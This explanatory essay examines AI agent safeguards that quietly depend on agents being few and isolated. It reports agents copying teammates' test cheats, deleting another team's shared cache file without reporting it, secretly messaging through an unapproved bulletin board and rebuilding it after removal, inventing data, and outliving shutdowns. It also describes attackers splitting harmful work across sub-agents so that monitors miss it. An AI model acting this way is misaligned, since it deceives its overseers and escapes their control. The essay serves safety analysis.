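# AI agent safeguards that assume few agents and little contact between them

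## What does it mean for a safeguard to depend on agents being few?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. It plans a step, acts through tools such as a file editor or a web browser, observes the result and plans again. Each running copy counts as one agent. Companies use safeguards, which are any practices meant to prevent, catch or limit harm from an agent. One of the simplest is human approval. The agent can read freely, but it must wait for a person to agree before it deletes a database table or sends an email.

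Suppose one agent asks a person for approval twenty times a day, and each careful answer takes three minutes. The person spends an hour a day on approvals and has time to look up what each request would do. With a thousand agents, the same person would get 20,000 requests a day, and answering them carefully would take a thousand hours. Either the agents wait in a growing queue or the person starts approving requests without checking them, even though the approval rule and each agent's behavior haven't changed.

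Approval can also fail with only two agents. For example, two agents might be cleaning up the same storage account, which holds two copies of a backup, and each agent might have its own human approver with unlimited time. One agent asks to delete copy A because copy B exists, while the other asks to delete copy B because copy A exists. Each request is sensible on its own, so both approvers agree and both copies are deleted.

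The storage account is an example of a shared environment, which is anything that several agents read and change, such as a codebase, market, website, file system or queue. Interaction density is how often other agents affect an agent per unit of time, whether by message or through a shared environment. The approver was overworked because there were too many agents, which could have happened even with an interaction density of zero. Losing the backup took only two agents and a single interaction between them.

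A safeguard depends on agents being few if it protects well while agents are few or seldom meet, but protects badly when that changes, even though the agents themselves are no worse. Many safeguards don't depend on this. For example, a thousand agents without permission to write to the customer database can't corrupt it any more than one can.

### Five things that usually grow together

"Few agents" is loose shorthand for at least five conditions: the number of agents, their contact (how many other agents can affect a given one), their speed (how quickly they react), their similarity (how much they have in common, such as a model or a set of instructions), and their dependence on shared resources. Interaction density increases with contact and speed.

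*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains why the five tend to rise together in practice. Software is easy to duplicate, so a developer can spread the huge cost of training one model over millions of copies, which raises both the number of agents and their similarity. As people deploy agents more widely, the agents also encounter each other more often. But any of the five can rise alone, and distinguishing them is useful because they break different safeguards.

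An experiment by Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, comes close to increasing only the number of agents. Vaid gave coding agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass, and told them not to write code that merely games the tests. When the record of their teammates' work was empty, agents cheated in 0 of 155 cases in teams of 7 and in 2 of 159 cases in teams of 256. Each agent behaved almost the same in the much larger team, but a person who had to approve each agent's actions would have had far more actions to review.

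The record's content mattered far more. When the record showed only honest work, 4% of agents cheated, compared with 94% when it showed a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted. So whether contact is harmful depends on what agents learn through it, and its effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. The safeguard at risk is the testing of a single agent before release. Several of the models that copied the cheat had seldom cheated on their own, so testing one agent at a time would have shown little wrong with them.

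The number of agents does not determine how much contact they have, either. A company can run ten thousand agents isolated from one another, or ten that all edit the same file. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) lists what governs contact: who can address whom, which outputs are visible to which agents and after what delay, whether agents act in turn or all at once, what they remember, and which tools they share. Designers choose most of these.

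To see the effect of speed, suppose two shop agents each set a price 1% above the last price the other posted. If they take turns once a day, a manager who checks every evening sees a 1% rise and can stop it. If they take turns once a second, the price rises by about 82% in a minute. The number of agents, their pricing rule and the link between them are the same in both cases, but any safeguard that works at human pace fails in the second.

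Similarity between agents is harmful because it makes them fail at the same time. Suppose each of a thousand agents has a 1% chance of misreading a certain kind of instruction on a given day. If they differ enough to fail independently, about ten get it wrong each day, and somebody fixes ten mistakes. If they are copies of one model with one set of instructions, there may be no mistakes on most days and close to a thousand on a bad one, though the average is still ten. A safeguard sized for the average then fails on the bad day. An agent that checks the work of another copy of itself may also share its blind spots, though this risk can be overstated. In one of Vaid's experiments, the reviewer ran on the same model as the workers and approved only 1 of 172 cheats.

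Agents can also harm each other without communicating if they rely on the same resource. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, which stores partly built software so that programmers don't have to rebuild it. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. If each team had had its own cache, the deletion would not have affected the other team. A company that moves fifty agents from fifty separate disks to one shared disk increases this risk, even if the number of agents and the communication between them stay the same.

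The essay *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, from November 2025, opens with a fictional large-scale disaster of this sort. A major cloud provider has an outage, and agents at many internet companies respond by renting servers from other cloud firms. Those firms' agents treat the flood of requests as a possible attack and lock out new customers. The story isn't evidence of how likely such a disaster is, but it illustrates how spare servers can be a good safeguard for one company and still fail when many companies rely on the same ones.

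### Pairs, groups and counts

The work that agents create, such as approvals to give or logs to read, grows in proportion to the number of agents, N. The number of possible pairs grows faster. Each agent can pair with N − 1 others, and each pair includes two agents, so there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Ten agents form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500, which is 11,100 times as many pairs for a hundred times as many agents. At one minute per pair, a tester working nonstop would need 45 minutes for the ten agents and about 347 days for the thousand.

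The number of possible groups grows even faster. N agents can form 2^N − N − 1 groups of two or more, because each agent is either in a group or out of it, which gives 2^N selections, and the empty selection and the N single agents don't count. Ten agents can form 1,013 groups, few enough for a laboratory to test one by one, but forty agents can form about a trillion.

| Agents (N) | Possible pairs | Possible groups of two or more | Expected failures, one run each, at 0.8% |
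|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 4,950 | about 10^30 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 10^301 | 8 |
| 1,000,000 | about 500 billion | about 10^301,030 | 8,000 |

These figures for pairs and groups are upper limits, not forecasts. Agents that work for different customers mostly have no reason to interact, people divide large jobs among small teams, and a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, which makes 768 links out of 32,640 possible pairs, or about 2.4%. If each agent still had six neighbours, doubling the network to 512 agents would double the links and roughly quadruple the possible pairs, but contact per agent would stay the same.

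A shared environment can undo this. If 256 agents all read one file, there are only 256 connections to the file, but anything one agent writes there can reach the other 255. Vaid describes any shared repository, team record or common memory as a channel through which one violation can reach every agent. Faisal reports that in July 2026, during a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have had no contact with each other passed over 70,000 messages through an unapproved bulletin board. A single post on a board that all the agents can read is enough to reach everyone, whereas 70,000 private messages with one recipient each could have linked at most a tenth of the 719,400 possible pairs.

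The last column of the table does not depend on contact between agents. It comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI testing company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures the share of runs in which agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least of the 20 models, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%.

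At a cheating rate of 0.8%, a team that makes ten runs a day would see a case roughly every two weeks and could sort each one out by hand. A million runs would contain about 8,000 cases. Whatever keeps the agent honest in the other 99.2% of runs still works just as well, but people have many more cases to deal with. An overworked approver fails differently, because the protection on each agent gets weaker as more agents arrive. Where one case is enough to do the harm, only a small number of runs is tolerable. If runs fail independently, the chance of at least one case of cheating passes 50% at the 87th run.

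None of this gives a cheating rate for agents at work. Gray Swan's researchers built those scenarios to test for cheating, and ordinary work may offer more or fewer openings for a shortcut. The test is also small. Faisal reports five repeats of each variant and wide confidence intervals. For Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%, the interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, or 12,000 to 78,000 cases in a million runs. The measured rate also depends on how cheating is defined and detected. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the scope of a test or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. It finds cases with an automated monitor and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor can miss some.

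Evidence from real use has the opposite gap. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified user reports of misbehaving agents from public posts, 217 of them labelled as reward hacking, the technical name for this kind of cheating. Nobody knows how many runs the reports came from, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating the company's internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. Because this approach starts from work that agents are actually given, it is a better way to estimate how often they misbehave in deployment than a purpose-built test.

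### When the assumption is silent

Every safeguard has limits, and a limit is not a defect. A lift, for example, is safe only up to a certain load, so its makers print that load on a plate in the cabin and fit a sensor that stops the lift from moving above it. A silent assumption is one that was true when somebody designed the safeguard, but that no document states, and nothing detects when it stops being true.

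The assumption that agents are few is hard to find partly because it was once true, so nobody made a mistake that a later reviewer could catch. Pierucci and colleagues grant that treating the single model as the unit of safety was broadly adequate when the usual arrangement was one model answering one query. Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. They attribute this neglect partly to the rarity of multi-agent systems at the time and partly to the many unsolved problems of single agents. Both reasons are fair, but a company can't use them to decide when to recheck the assumption.

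A policy might require that a person approve every destructive action without stating a maximum number of agents per person, because there was only one agent when it was written. The missing measurement does more harm than this missing statement. An approval log lists an action, a name and a time for each entry, whether there is one agent or a thousand. It doesn't record how long the person spent on each approval, so an auditor who checks only that every action was approved won't notice that this time has fallen from three minutes to almost none.

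Developers can make an assumption explicit and still not monitor whether it holds. Isolation was part of the plan on ExploitGym, yet the agents reached 70,000 messages, which suggests that no check on isolation was working or that nobody acted on it in time. At least one developer has begun to look for contact between agents. The system card that OpenAI published on 3 September 2026 has a section headed "Unintended Agent-to-agent Communication", part of which covers proactive searches. Monitoring the approver's case would take much less work, since it needs a record of how long each approval took and how many agents were waiting.

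## Which safeguards in use today assume few agents?

One way to find these safeguards is to imagine that a company runs a thousand times as many agents tomorrow and ask which safeguards would stop working. Everything else stays the same, including the staff, servers, rules, model and the reliability of each agent.

The table applies this test to eight common safeguards, and the last column lists what breaks each one. More agents usually means more contact between them, so the test also identifies safeguards that fail because of contact.

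| Safeguard | Hidden condition | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves risky actions | Requests arrive more slowly than people can check them | Number, speed |
| Each account has a rate limit | The service could cope if every account reached its limit at once | Number, shared resources |
| Developers test one agent before release | Other agents won't change how it behaves | Contact |
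| A monitor reads one agent's record at a time | A harmful plan shows up within a single record | Contact |
| Planners treat agents' errors as independent | Agents fail for different reasons, at different times | Similarity |
| A person shuts down a misbehaving agent | The person can find every copy, and stop copies faster than new ones start | Number, speed |
| Investigators trace harm to one responsible agent | One agent's action made the difference | Number, contact |
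| A service relies on its users being human | Every request costs somebody time and effort | Number, speed |

A rate limit on each account is a per-agent limit, which caps what one agent may do, however many others there are. A thousand accounts can each stay within the limit and together overload the service. Preventing that requires an aggregate limit, which caps what all agents together may do.

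Independence matters most when people rely on several checks. Three checkers that each miss one error in ten will together miss only one in a thousand if they fail independently, but one in ten if they all miss the same errors. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists shared weaknesses of this kind among six main ways a company's own group of agents can fail.

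Tests and monitoring both tend to cover one agent at a time. In the August 2026 essay *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson found almost no tests of groups in the system cards that developers publish with new models. Anderson also knows of no current monitoring method that goes beyond individual agents' records. If one agent carries out all four steps of a harmful job, its record shows the suspicious sequence, but if the steps are divided among four agents, every record may look innocent. Hackers exploited this in a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. They had Claude break the work into harmless-looking subtasks and gave those to separate sub-agents, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to recognise what the subtasks added up to. A company that divides a large job among agents for speed unintentionally scatters the evidence in the same way.

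### What official texts ask for

The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the EU AI Act's rule that high-risk AI systems must be designed so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. Because the rule describes a result, a company whose staff approve thousands of requests unread would struggle to show that it complies. *Article 14* also requires oversight to match "the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and a regulator could treat the number of copies running as part of that context. But the rule covers the risks of many agents only if it is interpreted this way, because its duties concern a system and the people who oversee it.

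The rule specifies a number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must normally verify critical decisions. It does not limit how many decisions each person may verify. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* page, the rule applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I.

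The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's regulator IMDA, acknowledges that continuous human oversight of all agents' work "becomes impractical at scale". It recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, along with regular audits of whether the approval still works. The May 2026 version adds a section on multi-agent risks, covering the uncontrolled spread of agents within a company and group behaviour that nobody can predict by testing each agent alone. It also advises companies to monitor how often and how quickly people respond to agents and overrule them, which would help to reveal approvers who no longer read what they approve.

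One of IMDA's case studies shows that a sensible safeguard can depend on the number of requests. Dayos, a software company, scored each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent now handles 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30% and doesn't touch the other 10%. If there were a thousand times as many requests, Dayos would have to reassess whether people could realistically review them, even though no request would be riskier.

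In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand advise organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also note that some agents can start sub-agents, and that interactions between agents can lead to instability. In one of their scenarios, agents keep revising their plans and handing each other unclear subtasks until the traffic strains the whole system. Each of those subtasks could pass as low-risk, so a rule that judges tasks one by one wouldn't prevent the overload.

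The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment backed by more than 30 countries, also covers both problems. As *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, the report found that people have fewer chances to step in when an agent goes wrong and that interactions between agents add further risks.

Reid and colleagues, who wrote for the Australian government at the research organisation Gradient Institute, identify four practices that many agents put under stress:

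- **Attribution** means working out which agent caused an outcome, and on whose behalf. The relevant facts may be scattered across many agents' records.
- **Authorisation** means ensuring that each agent acts within what somebody has allowed. This gets harder when agents can start other agents and pass tasks to them.
- **Oversight** means keeping agents' activity visible to people who can understand it and intervene. The activity to follow grows with the number of agents.
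- **Evaluation** means establishing that a system is fit for its purpose, both before release and during use. For a group of agents, this means testing the group.

Human oversight assumes that reviewers can keep up with agents' requests. A company should make this condition explicit by setting a maximum review load for each person, and should slow or pause agents or add reviewers when requests exceed it.

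### Harm without a decisive step

After an accident, investigators often look for the step without which the harm wouldn't have happened. They can miss it because the log is incomplete or too tangled to follow, and better records help with both problems. But Reid and colleagues also describe diffuse causation, in which many individually reasonable actions combine to cause the harm and there is no decisive step to find.

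One of their examples is a team of agents that shares a daily pool of credits for an online service. Suppose the pool covers 10,000 requests and a thousand agents each try to make 12. The pool runs out and all the agents' work stalls. Removing any one agent would have reduced demand only from 12,000 requests to 11,988, so no single agent made the difference. Preventing the shortage would have required removing at least 167 agents, no matter which ones. If two agents had tried to make 6,000 requests each, removing either one would have prevented it.

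Suppose N agents each use an amount c of a resource with capacity K. Removing one agent prevents the overload only if (N − 1)c ≤ K < Nc, so the excess can be no larger than one agent's share. That share is half of the total use with two agents but a thousandth with a thousand, so a search for one agent whose removal would have prevented the overload will usually fail in the larger group unless the overload is tiny.

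Even when the steps are known, people can disagree about which one mattered. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file for it, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people kept telling them it did not exist. It is reasonable to blame o3 for inventing the list, but the other agents might not have searched for it without Sonnet's file.

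Logs can also point to the wrong agent. Anderson reports that during UK AISI's tests, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub that other agents had created. An investigator who checked only the account name would have blamed the agent that created the account. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar risk. If an intruder takes control of a trusted purchasing agent, the payments look normal in the log because an approved agent made them.

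Giving every running copy its own identity would solve the problem of borrowed accounts but not the empty credit pool. For cases like the pool, Reid and colleagues suggest assigning responsibility in advance to a role, such as the owner of the system. The pool's owner would then have to fix the shortage even if nobody could say which agent should have behaved differently. This works less well when the agents belong to different companies and nobody owns the whole system.

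### Sub-agents that outlive a shutdown

Shutting down an agent is simpler when there is only one process to stop. If the agent has started sub-agents, they may keep running after it stops, without anyone knowing. For example, if one agent starts ten sub-agents, each of those starts ten more, and each of those starts another ten, there are 1,111 agents in total, and stopping the first could leave the other 1,110 running.

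Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown pass down the chain, with each agent stopping the ones it started. This stops every agent only if every link works. If each link passes on the signal 99% of the time, an average of about 32 of the 1,111 agents will still be running, nearly all of them at the bottom of the chain. If there were only the first ten sub-agents, the average would be 0.1.

They also recommend a time limit on each agent, which works even when a signal gets lost. But if each agent has an hour and can start new ones with a fresh hour, the group can outlast any individual limit, so a sub-agent needs to expire no later than the agent that started it. They also recommend capping how many sub-agents may run at once. This aggregate limit bounds the damage from leftover agents but doesn't stop them.

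Without these measures, somebody has to find and stop the leftover agents by hand. Suppose that person can stop six agents a minute, and each running agent starts a new one every ten minutes. Thirty agents start three a minute, so the person can eventually stop them all. A hundred agents start ten a minute, so the group keeps growing. The turning point, 60 agents, is a critical population size, meaning a size above which a group behaves differently from smaller groups of the same agents.

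Partial shutdowns have the same weakness. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, a company lowers a purchasing agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. With a thousand agents, a permission change has to reach every running copy, or each copy has to check its permissions again before it acts.

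Stopping agents doesn't remove what they leave behind, either. Anderson reports that OpenAI's agents set up a hidden message board, that OpenAI cleared it without noticing what it was, and that the agents eventually set it up again. It's hard to know how often shutdowns fail in ordinary companies, partly because failures that companies discover internally seldom become public, as Reid and colleagues point out.

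### Services that rely on human patience

Many services get a manageable number of requests partly because they take effort to use, even though nobody designed that effort as a safeguard. Suppose a city issues 100,000 parking fines a year, and appealing one takes an hour of tedious form-filling. Only 2% of drivers appeal, so the appeals office gets 2,000 cases a year, well within its capacity of 3,000. If agents learn to write an appeal in a minute and 20% of drivers use one, the office gets 20,000 cases. A limit of one appeal per driver wouldn't reduce that number, because each driver has filed only one honest appeal. The office could cope only while fewer than about 3% of drivers appealed, a threshold it had never needed to work out.

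An hour of form-filling deters busy people as well as people with weak cases, so some of the appeals filed without that barrier will deserve to succeed. But the office now needs more staff or a deliberate deterrent, such as a deposit that it refunds to drivers who win.

The effort of filling in forms used to limit demand. Agents remove that effort, and making forms harder for machines is unlikely to restore it. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) argues that interfaces for people can't effectively keep machines out, because agents can read and operate web pages and are getting better at CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from software. The paper presents this as a benefit because it makes it easier for customers to leave dominant platforms.

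*RADAR* (2026) cautions that an obstacle to agents on a government website isn't necessarily a fault, and that some improvements help malicious automation as much as legitimate use. It favours rate limits over blocking, with extra checks when behaviour looks suspicious. Those measures suit a single program that sends thousands of requests, but they wouldn't catch 20,000 agents that each file one appeal without behaving suspiciously.

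*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes giving anonymous personal agents free access, limited to the rate of an anonymous human visitor. But an agent that browses at a human pace 24 hours a day makes as many requests as 24 people who browse for an hour each, and one person may run several agents. The proposal lets each publisher set limits to suit its capacity, so a publisher could lower them as agents multiply if it noticed the increase in time.

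Some harm doesn't show up as server load. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) opposes indiscriminate bans on agents and supports restrictions where agents demonstrably do harm. But it accepts that agents might move too fast for people to take part even when a site's servers cope easily, and that some spaces may rightly keep agents out. Requiring proof of harm is reasonable for a forum that gets busier gradually and can change its rules within a day, but an appeals office could have a year's backlog before it had the proof.

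A company might offer separate entrances for people and agents, but Reid and colleagues note that an undeclared agent can still use the human one. So the company's own customer-service agent, which its developers tested only with people, may increasingly deal with customers' agents, and the company may not know when that began.

### Safeguards that depend less on numbers

Narrow permissions that forbid an action outright still work with a thousand times as many agents. Permissions that allow each agent a limited amount of an action are weaker, because the amounts add up. If an agent can issue refunds of up to $20 without approval and makes 50 a day, it can lose at most $1,000 a day. A thousand such agents can lose $1 million a day without exceeding their permissions, unless a shared budget limits the total.

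Agents can also combine their permissions. If one agent can read customer records and another can send email, the two can leak the records by exchanging messages, even if neither could do so alone. Reid and colleagues therefore advise companies whose agents deal with unknown outsiders to consider what those agents can do together. An agent can also ask another with wider permissions to act for it, and language models tend to trust such requests. Rechecking authority at every sensitive action helps, and software can do this without taking up anyone's attention.

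For OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA gives the common advice to use several agents with narrow roles instead of a single all-powerful one. This limits the damage if an attacker takes over one agent, but it also creates more agents to track and more handovers between them. It therefore works best when each agent can pass on only specific kinds of request.

Undoing mistakes also helps less when many agents build on each other's work. A company can withdraw access that an agent granted by mistake, but other agents may already have copied the data and used it.

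Isolation does more than any of these to keep contact low, so an isolated agent's mistake stays where it happened. But isolated agents can still compete for the same servers or budget, and no barrier is perfect. If one run in 100,000 escapes, a company that makes ten runs a day will wait about 27 years on average for the first escape, while a company that makes 10,000 a day will wait ten days.

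## How many agents are running now, and how often do they meet?

Nobody has published a count of all the AI agents now running. Web companies count requests, platforms count accounts, and a few developers have said how many agents they used for a particular job. These figures clearly show that the number of agents is rising fast from a low base. It is much harder to tell how often agents affect each other.

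### What web traffic shows

The most quoted figure comes from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports Cloudflare's finding that bots made 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026, the month Cloudflare says they overtook people. A bot is any program that requests pages automatically, and few bots are AI agents.

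Even the date is doubtful. Belson's *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* reports that in January 2025, non-AI bots already made half of all page requests, and people made about 43%. On 2 December, people made 47%, non-AI bots made 44%, and Google's crawler, which collects pages for both search and AI training, made about 5%. All other AI bots made roughly 4%. The bots' share also depends on which requests are counted. Weiss (2026), also using Cloudflare's data, puts bots at 30.5% of all web traffic in the first quarter of 2026, but at more than half of page requests. One likely reason is that a person's browser also fetches a page's images and scripts, which many bots skip.

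Most AI bots aren't agents either. A crawler can strain a website, but it doesn't plan, act for a user or respond to what other crawlers do. Weiss found that 89.3% of AI crawling in that quarter was for training models. Among crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify, training rose from 22% of requests in spring 2025 to 52% in June 2026, according to *Content Independence Day, one year on* by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear. Crawlers that mix training with search or agent use made over 36% of the June 2026 requests, leaving less than 12% for everything else. Yet Weiss and colleagues describe bots passing half of all traffic as a milestone for "agent traffic".

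HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) counts agents separately. Traffic from AI agents and from browsers with built-in agents grew 7,851% in a year, to about 80 times its earlier level. The company says this growth was from "a very low base", and in December 2025 agents still made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic. HUMAN doesn't give agents' share of all automated traffic, but 1.7% of Belson's 4% would be about 0.07% of page requests, or roughly one in 800 of those made by bots. This is a rough estimate, since the two companies see different websites and classify bots differently. The share may not stay this small for long, since another 80-fold rise would take agents to nearly 6% of the page requests made in late 2025.

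Both companies sell products for managing bots, which gives them a reason to publicise the 7,851% rather than the 1.7%, though it doesn't make their measurements wrong. Their counts can also be too low or too high. Osmonbekov notes that detection systems miss agents that browse like people, and HUMAN found that many requests sent under the names of ChatGPT, Mistral or Perplexity came from somebody else.

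Web traffic is a poor measure of how many agents are running, because an agent comparing flights may load hundreds of pages while one editing code inside a company may load none. It is also a poor measure of contact between agents. Two agents that read the same product page don't normally affect each other, but if one buys the last item, the other can't buy it. In HUMAN's data, 77% of agent activity was on product and search pages and 2.3% was on checkout pages.

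### The largest groups

The largest known group of agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that this group solved the problem in September 2026 with around 10,000 agents running at once, about 40 times as many as in Vaid's largest teams. The agents solved it about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them, and in the process sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

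If 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours and sent all the messages, each would have sent about three an hour. The real rate is uncertain because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems during that time and had several groups working on this one. The agents used about 48,000 tokens per message, so they did a lot of work between messages.

OpenAI did not report how many agents read each message, so three messages sent per hour could mean very little contact or a great deal. Each agent would have received about three an hour if each message had one reader, but about 30,000 an hour, or more than eight a second, if the whole group read every message. The message count also leaves out some contact between groups. Agents could send messages only within their own group, but OpenAI used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and gave them to other groups.

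Groups of this size are still exceptional. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity. *The work now within reach* reports on everyday use. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. If an agent-workday means eight hours of running time, that is about 25 agent-hours, or one agent running around the clock for each person at work. But 25 agents running for an hour each would give the same total, so the figure doesn't show how many agents run at the same time.

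Any count also depends on what counts as one agent. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models how a population of rogue agents could grow by taking over computers. It treats a controller and its sub-agents as one unit when they act as one system, so a coding assistant with ten sub-agents is one unit, even though eleven copies are running. This definition suits the question of whether a population can add new members, but anyone who has to review the agents' actions or supply the servers they run on needs the number of copies.

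### How companies connect their agents

The best evidence on contact between agents in ordinary companies comes from Reid and colleagues, who consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in 2026 and found that organisations have many agents but rarely connect them deliberately. Agents that work for different employees may still meet when they use the same document, calendar or codebase.

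The main exception is in programming, where a coding tool may start several worker agents and give each one part of a job. Customer service systems also sometimes contain several agents, but these usually work in sequence. One agent decides what a query is about and passes the entire case to a specialist agent, so often only one is active at a time. This leaves little room for misunderstandings and means a company can own dozens of agents that have almost no contact with each other.

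These findings come from conversations, not a survey. Reid and colleagues thank ten people for advice on industry practice and give no percentages. Companies are also likely to know more about the connections they designed than about accidental ones. Suppose one employee's agent moves a meeting to the afternoon, and a colleague's agent moves it back to the morning. The two agents could repeat this all day without exchanging a message, and a list of the company's connected agents wouldn't include them.

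This kind of accidental contact could grow without anyone deciding to connect agents. Reid and colleagues point out that suppliers now build agents into everyday office software, so non-technical staff get them by default.

### OpenClaw and Moltbook

Consumers can adopt agents faster than companies because they don't need approval from a risk department. OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, runs on its user's own machine, so its copies are hard to count from outside. It connects to messaging apps and has a scheduler, called a heartbeat, that by default starts a checklist of recurring tasks every 30 minutes (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, *Form Without Function*, 2026).

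Many OpenClaw agents joined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Moltbook soon advertised 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz got into its database and reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that these agents had only 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program, and people could pose as agents when posting. The 1.5 million was therefore a count of registrations, and nobody knows how many agents were running.

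The figure is much lower if it includes only accounts that posted or commented. Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026), in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, found 183,565 such accounts between 28 January and 31 July. Only 45,507 of them, about a quarter, commented, writing 17.7 million comments in total.

Little of it was conversation. Zerhoudi and colleagues studied the first 40 days and found that 59.6% of posts got no comments. Of the discussions that did have comments, 85.6% had no replies to them, and in 91.4% the author of the post never came back to comment. When one agent responded to another, the other also responded to it in only 3.3% of cases, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. A language model trained to recognise arguments found no argumentative connection between 64.6% of comments and the posts they answered.

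Other measurements of the same site differ widely. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), an early study, found that about 20% of replies between agents went both ways, though the median agent had replied to only one other. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), which covers 78 days, counts 1,774 pairs of agents that had responded to each other. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 18,855 such pairs over a period about half as long. This tenfold gap may come from differences in how the researchers collected and defined these exchanges, but its size, for a public website, is a reason to be careful with any single figure for contact.

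These reply counts don't include the instructions that Moltbook's agents got from the site itself. When an agent joined, it added a step to its heartbeat that told it to fetch a file of instructions from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follow them. After Moltbook redesigned that file at the start of March, the number of posts per day halved. So agents that almost never had a conversation could still change their behaviour together, because they all took instructions from the same file.

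### Which conditions have changed

Of the five conditions that make up "few agents", the number of agents has clearly changed. Dependence on shared resources has probably risen with it. Osmonbekov reports that agents send 70% of the commands that fetch data from the payments company Stripe. HUMAN's figures show that 94% of agent traffic goes to retail, media and travel sites.

Agents that respond automatically already interact quickly. On Moltbook, half of the posts that got a comment got their first within 55 seconds, too soon for a person to review each exchange. It is harder to judge how similar agents are. OpenAI's bots generated about 69% of the AI-driven traffic that HUMAN observed, but most of that was crawling and simple page fetching, so it doesn't show how many agents run on the same model.

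Contact between agents has risen in research groups and coding tools, where developers want agents to work together. There is little sign yet that companies are deliberately connecting their agents across departments, let alone with other companies' agents. Safeguards that fail when there are too many agents, such as human approval, are therefore likely to come under strain first. Safeguards that fail when agents interact have been tested less in ordinary companies, so their record there is weak evidence that they would still work if contact increased.

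### What it would take to measure contact

Nobody appears to measure contact between agents across the economy. OpenAI counted messages and the Moltbook researchers counted replies, but agents also come into contact through shared files.

A full measurement would need a separate identity for every running copy and a timestamped log of what each one read and wrote. It would also need the history of each shared item, so that an analyst could tell whose changes an agent had seen. If an agent opens 20 files in a shared codebase in an hour, and other agents have changed six of them since it last looked, it has come across other agents' work six times.

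An agent may see a change without being affected by it. To measure how often changes affect the agent, researchers could run the same task with and without them, much as Vaid varied the record of teammates' work. If the agent acted differently in two of the six cases, its interaction density would be two per hour. Researchers couldn't repeat every task this way, but a random sample would give an estimate.

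One company's logs would still miss part of the contact between agents. If assistants from two companies edit the same document, each company may have a record only of its own assistant's actions. The company that hosts the document could see both assistants' actions, but it would have to know that they were agents. An assistant using an employee's account looks like the employee.

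## How many agents can people review?

Suppose one person can review 30 requests an hour and each agent makes two an hour. That reviewer can handle at most fifteen agents. The practical limit is lower because requests arrive at uneven intervals and some take longer to review than others.

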